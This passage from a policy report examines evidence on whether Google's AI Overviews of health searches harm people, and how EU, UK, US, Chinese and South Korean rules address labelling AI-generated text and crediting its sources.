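It also weakens Google's complaint about incomplete screenshots. A screenshot of only the first few lines may leave out advice to see a doctor, but many readers see only those lines too, so they can miss that advice even if Google is right that the full summary included it.

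Moving the disclaimer to the top would help people recognise AI text, but it might not have prevented the misunderstandings the charities feared. A man who has just concluded that his liver is healthy has no obvious reason to consult a professional. He needs to read, beside the numbers, that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A general warning could not have corrected the pancreatic cancer summary, which needed different advice.

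Google has redesigned AI Overviews since Gregory's report, so the warnings may have moved. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 health organisations had signed an open letter to the UK government by 2 November 2026. Among other things, the signatories want mandatory warnings where health information is AI-generated and may contain inaccuracies. The letter covers chatbots as well as search engines, so it isn't evidence of what Google's pages looked like that month.

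### Whether anyone has come to harm

The Guardian's examples show that bad advice appeared on the results page, but not that anyone followed it. There appears to be no published case in which an AI Overview led to an injury, a late diagnosis or a missed treatment.

The closest evidence comes from a survey about AI in general. In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked whether information or advice from AI had led people to skip seeing a healthcare provider they otherwise would have seen. Among people who had recently used AI for health, 14% said yes, which Gallup estimates represents 14 million American adults. This estimate looks high given the survey's other main result, reported by HealthDay (2026), that one in four adults use AI for health information. 14% of a quarter is 3.5% of adults, or roughly 9 million people,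 so Gallup may have used a broader count of users.

Some people who skipped a doctor's visit will have learned, correctly, that a minor problem would clear up by itself, and the survey can't separate them from people who needed treatment. Among recent users, 27% said they turned to AI because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they couldn't. According to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 22% believed AI had helped them identify a problem sooner, and 19% felt it had allowed them to skip a medical test, though skipping a test could be good or bad.

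In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had asked AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Young adults were the least likely to follow up. PBS takes a reassuring view of the polls, noting that about eight in ten adults had still gone to a health professional for information in the past year. That figure doesn't rule out delays in care, since someone can see a doctor about one problem and ignore another.

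All these questions concern AI that people knew they were using, so they probably miss most decisions that people based on a search summary.

In the forum's announcement of the letter, Knut Schroeder, a GP in Bristol, says he frequently has to debunk inaccurate information from AI. He adds that patients may delay seeking care for serious symptoms, or arrive overly anxious after misdiagnosing themselves. He doesn't describe a particular case or distinguish chatbots from search summaries.

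Calls to charities' helplines might also fall if people no longer reach the websites where they once found support. A Patient Information Forum survey of its members found that more than six in ten hadn't noticed a fall in demand for their services, although some reported fewer calls to helplines and less use of forums. This suggests that demand for most charities' services has fallen less than their web traffic, but it doesn't show whether the people who stopped visiting were well informed.

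The lack of documented injuries is only weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because hardly anyone can record one. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

The liver example shows how a case could go unrecorded. A hospital would record that a patient missed an appointment, but not that he had searched for his test results the night before. If he returned a year later with advanced disease, he might not mention the search or know that AI had written the answer. A doctor who asked about the search and repeated it could get a different summary or none.

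Researchers could identify some of these cases by saving summaries as people receive them, with their consent, and later asking about appointments and treatment. Clinics could also ask patients who seek care late for a serious illness what they had read, and keep a copy if it is still on their phone. The signatories of the November letter want the UK government to set up a framework for monitoring how AI-generated health information affects patient safety. To capture harm from search summaries, the framework would have to include patients who say they have never used AI.

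## Rules on labelling AI text and naming its sources

The UK now requires Google to credit the websites its AI summaries draw on with a clear link, but not to tell readers that AI wrote the text. The mandatory warnings that health organisations called for in November 2026 would fill that gap. The European Union requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but not where AI text came from. Google therefore probably has to tell readers in the EU that AI is involved in its summaries.

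### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to *EU AI Act Update*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

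Article 50 puts some duties on providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and others on deployers, which use one professionally. Google is the provider of AI Overviews, and being based outside the EU doesn't exempt it. Google is probably also the deployer, since it decides when to show them.

| Part of Article 50 | Who has the duty | What they must do | Whether it covers AI Overviews |
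|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Provider | Tell people they are interacting with AI | Probably |
| Paragraph 2 | Provider | Mark AI text so that software can detect it | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Paragraph 4 | Deployer | Label AI text published to inform the public | Unclear |
| Paragraph 5 | Both | Give this information clearly and in time | Wherever another paragraph does |

Paragraph 3 concerns systems that read people's emotions or sort them by their physical features, so it has no bearing on search summaries.

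Paragraph 1 covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The European Commission counts a single question and reply as an interaction. It excludes AI search tools that retrieve information "without generating or modifying content". That description fits the ranked results but not the AI Overview above them.

None of the examples for this paragraph is an AI Overview, so Google could argue that AI Overviews are exempt. The Commission exempts background systems whose output people see but can't respond to, and Google could say that a searcher is using a search engine and merely sees some AI text on the page. That argument weakened in May 2026, when Google let people ask follow-up questions from inside an AI Overview.

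If paragraph 1 applies, a general notice at the foot of the results page won't be enough. Where a service mixes AI replies with content that people have selected, the Commission expects the company to identify which parts AI generated, and it gives "Services on this website use AI" as an example of a notice that is too vague. AI now writes nearly all the answers under "People also ask", but the reader opens a ready-made question instead of typing one, and it is debatable whether that counts as an interaction.

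A company doesn't have to tell people they are using an AI system if this is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission says this exception applies only when there is almost no doubt, and never when the system is open to the general public, including children, older people and people who know little about AI. It adds that people may know AI systems exist without recognising one when they use it. The CMA's interviews support this, since some regular users of AI assistants had read Google's summaries without realising they were AI-generated.

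### Whether the heading is enough

Paragraph 5 requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people by their first interaction. The European Commission considers a notice clear if it is noticeable and easy to understand, and distinguishable if it is easy to tell apart from its surroundings. A notice fails if people can easily miss it in normal use, for example if it is buried in a menu or in terms that few people read.

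The heading "AI Overview" does well on some of these points because it names AI directly and appears above the text, before the reader starts. The small print at the end of a long health summary would do much worse if it were the only notice. If the heading disappeared in the EU, as it did from some desktop summaries in October 2026, Google would have little else to show that it labels the text as AI-generated.

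It is less certain that the heading is noticeable enough. About a fifth of the people who saw a summary in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues later said there hadn't been one. A regulator could cite this as evidence that readers easily miss the heading. Google could reply that four fifths did notice the summary, and that some of the others may have forgotten it. The guidelines don't specify how many people have to notice a label.

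Health searches may need more than the standard heading. The Commission thinks one prominent notice is enough in most situations, but that reminders and notices suited to the context are "likely to be necessary" in riskier ones, such as health advice, financial advice and legal assistance. On this view, a small heading that is enough for a summary of a film's plot may not be enough for one that gives the maximum dose of a painkiller.

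### Marks that readers can't see

Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read and to ensure that people have access to a tool that detects the mark. The European Commission lists "AI-generated summaries of text" among the things that need marking, so the requirement almost certainly covers AI Overviews.

The mark can be invisible, such as information attached to the content (metadata) or a watermark, which might be a slight statistical pattern in the words the model chooses. If a woman copies an AI Overview about her medicine into a message to her sister and the watermark survives, the sister can find out that AI wrote the text, but only if she thinks to put it through a detector. Companies must give people clear results at the time of "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone decides to check. The rule therefore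 helps only people who already suspect that AI wrote the text.

Marking doesn't show readers the sources either, so a summary could carry a perfect watermark and cite no pages. The Commission accepts provenance records as one way to mark content, but doesn't require companies to keep a full history of where the content came from.

Companies don't have to mark very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, so it is unclear whether Google must mark the AI-written descriptions on its source cards. The Commission may also exempt text that a system generates on the spot and people read immediately, without anyone storing or sharing it, but its examples are video games and virtual reality. This exemption would apply only if marking isn't technically feasible and people know the content comes from AI, so to use it for AI Overviews, Google would have to show that readers already know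 the summaries are AI-generated.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed this duty until 2 December 2026 for providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August. AI Overviews came late to France, but *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) dates the launch there to 22 July, early enough for Google to benefit from the delay. The Omnibus didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

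### Whether a summary counts as published

Paragraph 4 would help readers most, because it requires a visible label on the text itself. It applies to AI text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, which the European Commission says include public health. One of the Commission's examples is a lifestyle website's article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares how diets affect a disease. An AI Overview about diet and pancreatic cancer has a similar subject.

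It is unclear whether AI Overviews count as "published" text. Text is published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether at the same time or one after another. The Commission gives two examples that support opposite conclusions about AI Overviews. A newspaper that puts an AI summary of an article on its website has published it, but a chatbot that summarises the news for one user hasn't.

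An AI Overview has something in common with both. Google writes it in response to a search, and The Eve Appeal got different text when it repeated its search for vaginal cancer symptoms. But thousands of people type the same common health questions, and if Google shows many of them the same wording, that seems no different from publishing a web page. Whether an Overview counts as published may depend on how often Google reuses it, which outsiders can't easily measure.

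If paragraph 4 applies, Google would have to put a label at the start of every summary on a matter of public interest, and readers would have to be able to see it without opening a menu or using a tool. Under paragraph 1, a single notice at the start of a session might be enough. Publishers can avoid the label if a person with relevant knowledge has checked the substance of the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Google could hardly claim to meet these conditions for summaries it generates within seconds of a search.

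### The code of practice and enforcement

In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the rules on invisible marks and on published text. It doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, the duty that matters most for search summaries.

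Companies that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules when the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the office would probably handle a complaint about the heading. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

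### California, China and South Korea

The main duties in California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, cover AI-generated images, video and sound, but not text. Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in this content, let users add a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The law therefore doesn't require Google, which is based in California, to label an ordinary AI Overview.

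China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text. Services that generate it must put a visible notice at the beginning, at the end, at a suitable point in the middle or nearby, and a hidden mark in the data of any file. The rules matter for Baidu, which showed a summary for nearly all the Chinese health questions in Li, Guan and colleagues' audit. But someone who reads only the opening lines may miss a notice at the end.

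South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI and to indicate that AI generated the output. The second duty is closer to what searchers need because it applies to the answer itself. It also doesn't depend on whether a search counts as an interaction.

None of these three labelling rules makes a search engine name the pages a summary draws on.

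### The older rule for advertisements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, faced a similar problem with search advertisements. Its staff wrote to search companies in 2002 and 2013, advising them to make paid results easy to distinguish from other results. The 2013 letter recommended a visual cue, such as strong shading or a border, and a plainly worded label large enough to notice and close to the advertisement.

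The FTC's letters relied on the general ban on deception, under which the agency judges a page by the overall impression it gives reasonable consumers. A company can't defend a misleading page just by pointing to a label on it. The 2013 letter cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers hadn't recognised the advertisements at the top as different from ordinary results. Ofcom's more recent tests in Britain also suggest that searchers often miss the difference.

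The guidance is about payment, so it doesn't require search engines to say that AI wrote a summary. To apply the same reasoning to AI summaries, the FTC would have to show that readers are likely to be misled about who wrote the text, and that the mistake affects what they do. This is plausible in a health search, where someone might follow advice about a drug because they think a hospital wrote it. But nobody has measured how often people make that mistake.

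### Naming the sources in Britain

In October 2025 the CMA decided that Google has "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for its conduct. The CMA proposed the first rules in January 2026 and made one of them final on 3 June. Its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute websites' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features. Google must also give readers a clear way to reach that content. These duties took effect on 3 December 2026.

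The rule protects anyone who publishes content on the web, including the NHS and small charities as well as newspapers. It applies whenever the reader is in the UK, even if the website is American.

The notice doesn't require Google to tell readers that AI wrote the text. If Google removed the words "AI Overview" from its British pages and kept the links, it wouldn't breach this rule, though it might face a complaint under general consumer law. Better attribution could even make readers less likely to recognise AI text. If a paragraph about chemotherapy had a hospital's name clearly displayed beside it and no mention of AI, it would look very much like the hospital's own advice.

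The wording changed after the January proposal, which asked for "sufficient" attribution and mentioned sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), reports that many respondents wanted a stricter rule, such as "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google argued that it needed no rule because it already had good reasons to credit its sources. It also warned that it couldn't easily tell which pages had made a significant contribution, and might show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. It said this would make search worse and could lead to fewer clicks.

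The CMA dropped "significant contribution" and replaced "sufficient" with "clearly" and "accurately", but refused to prescribe a design. The final rule lets Google consider the reader's overall experience, the variety of sources and "design aesthetics". It is therefore unclear whether faded source cards, like those Google used before November 2026, would count as clear attribution.

### What accurate attribution means

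Accurate attribution could mean that Google used the page it credits or, more strictly, that the page supports the sentence beside it. If Google used the pages it cited for the question about a child's bumped head, it would pass the first test, but the unsupported advice to keep the child awake would fail the second.

The CMA wants attribution to let readers check whether an answer is true, which favours the stronger test. But the rule covers only content that Google collects from websites. If Gemini wrote a sentence from what it had learned in training, Google may have no particular page to credit. The rule also leaves open whether a summary can have no sources, like some in the September 2026 health audit.

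The CMA asks for an explanation of accuracy in general instead of figures. It considered making Google publish measures of how factual its AI answers are, but Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and wouldn't help publishers. The CMA dropped the idea, partly because readers couldn't compare Google's figures with those of rivals that didn't have to publish any. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. That comparison is relevant to competition, but someone with a new diagnosis needs to know how often the summaries are wrong, even if other companies' summaries are no more accurate.

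Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google should explain how it chooses which pages to credit, how it checks the credits and what a website can do about a wrong one. Some publishers also wanted a formal complaints procedure. The CMA thought this too onerous for a company that indexes billions of websites, and noted that Google already has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A charity that finds a dangerous mistake beside its name can therefore report it, but has no guarantee that Google will correct it.

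The CMA may judge the attribution rule by how many links the summaries contain and by evidence of whether readers trust the summaries. Neither measure would reveal a summary whose links don't support its claims, because in Li and Aral's experiment faulty links raised trust too. A better measure would be the share of statements that the linked page supports, which auditors already know how to estimate.

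### Letting websites withdraw

The same British rule requires Google to let websites keep their content out of AI Overviews while staying in the ranked results. Google must not lower their ranking or remove their snippets for opting out. Websites can withdraw whole sections now, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let them withdraw individual pages. The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), notes that Google had started to introduce parts of the opt-out control before the deadline.

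This is an awkward choice for a health charity. If Blood Cancer UK withdrew its leukaemia page from Google's AI summaries, Google could still write a summary from other websites and place it above the charity's link. The charity might win back few readers, and the summary might become less accurate. Withdrawing single pages will be more useful, because a charity could then withdraw only those that Google keeps misrepresenting. The CMA suggests this as the remedy for publishers who remain unhappy with how Google credits them.

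The control doesn't require Google to remove content that its models have already learned from, and Google may still obtain a withdrawn page through a public dataset that collected it legally. Google can also negotiate with a publisher over whether to use the control. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out. A large news company may be paid to give up that choice, but a small charity has much less bargaining power.

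Many publishers wanted Google to go further, with separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and separate crawlers to collect pages for search and for AI. Google replied that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one service, and that separate crawlers would have no real benefit for consumers. The CMA wasn't persuaded that the extra controls were necessary, and decided that one good control was more proportionate than two crawlers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre in Washington, had told the CMA that its proposals did not address the underlying causes of Google's market power.

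In its public response in March, Google (2026) supported the CMA's goals of fairness and publisher choice. It had already announced that it was developing an opt-out for AI features, so the dispute was mainly about how far the rules should go.

Websites will at least get better information. Google has to tell each publisher how often its content appears in AI features and how many readers click through, and to mark those visits so the publisher can see what the readers do next. A charity could then check whether people who arrive from a summary read about their symptoms or leave immediately. It won't be able to separate AI Overviews from AI Mode, because Google is allowed to combine the two in its figures.

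A second British rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so. This could help a health site that Google treats unfairly, but it doesn't require Google to prefer reliable medical sources or to tell readers why it chose the sources in a summary.

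### Cases in the EU and Turkey

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses online content for AI. It has since asked publishers whether Google's opt-out is good enough, with answers due by 28 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the replies may decide the matter.

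French publishers have put pressure on Google through French and EU regulators. In August a press association asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for the content in AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October five publisher groups sent the European Commission evidence from the French launch. Rijo notes that a fine in the EU case could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, more than three times the maximum percentage under Article 50.

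*Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Turkish interim order of 8 October that lets news publishers leave AI Overviews and AI Mode but stay in search. The order also bars Google from discriminating against them and entitles them to terms that reflect the value of their content. Because it applies to news publishers, it offers little to a hospital or a patients' charity.

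In the EU's largest recent decision on Google Search, the Commission found in July 2026 that Google ranks its own services, such as flight and shopping comparisons, more favourably than those of rivals, and fined it €460 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the finding does not include AI Overviews.

These cases concern fairness to other businesses. Even if publishers won them all, Google would have no new duty to tell readers that AI wrote a summary.

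### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising for health. The Act requires the largest search engines to assess the serious risks their services create for society, including risks to public health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A regulator could ask Google whether it has considered the risk that people mistake an AI summary for medical advice from a hospital, and what it has done to reduce that risk. The regulator wouldn't first have to decide whether an AI Overview is an interaction or a publication.

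In September 2025 an alliance of German media associations and campaign groups used this law to complain about AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the national regulator that handles such complaints. The alliance argued that the summaries draw readers away from the websites the summaries rely on and threaten media diversity. A complaint about health information could use the same route and cite audits and the examples that charities have collected.

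However, the law lets companies largely choose how to reduce a risk. Its list of possible measures includes prominent labels on fake images, sound and video, but not on text. Google could improve its summaries or withhold more of them without changing the heading. That might protect patients better than a label, but it would not help them recognise AI text.

### When people stop seeing the label

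The main argument against more notices is that people get used to them. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and wants notices to suit the context so that they remain effective. Trackers found summaries on over 80% of Google searches in October 2026. At that rate, someone who searches ten times a day would see the same warning more than fifty times a week, and would probably soon stop reading it.

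That is a reason to use labels selectively rather than drop them. Google could keep a short, consistent heading on every summary and save stronger notices for questions about symptoms, test results and medicines. It could also use the space for specific information, such as the caveat missing from the liver test summary. Readers have more reason to notice a sentence that changes with each question than a general warning.

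Readers also tire of links. Health summaries already tend to cite more pages than most people will open, so Google's objection to showing dozens of sources has some merit, even if it is partly self-interested. A rule that rewards Google for adding more sources would give readers more to check without making any claim easier to verify.

### Labels that are present and labels that people understand

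An inspector can largely check compliance with China's rule on where to put a notice by looking at a screenshot. The FTC's approach to advertisements depends on what consumers understand from the page, so checking that requires asking them.

The EU's rule falls between the two. Labels must be easy to notice and understand, including for children and people with disabilities when they are part of the audience, so a label can be present and still not meet the rule. But the guidelines don't require companies to test their labels on readers, and they set no minimum result for such a test.

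The Commission is stricter with companies that want to omit the notice, which have to assess and demonstrate that people would find it obvious they were dealing with AI. Google would need evidence about what its users recognise if it left out the heading on those grounds. As long as it keeps the heading, it has to comply with the rule on clarity, but it doesn't have to show that any particular share of readers knows what the heading means.

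Regulators could close that gap without a new law. The AI Office could ask Google for any tests it has run on the heading, or commission an identification test. The sample should include older people, people who have never used a chatbot and people searching on a phone. If many participants thought a hospital or health service had written the summary, even with the words "AI Overview" on the page, the regulator would have good grounds to require a clearer label.
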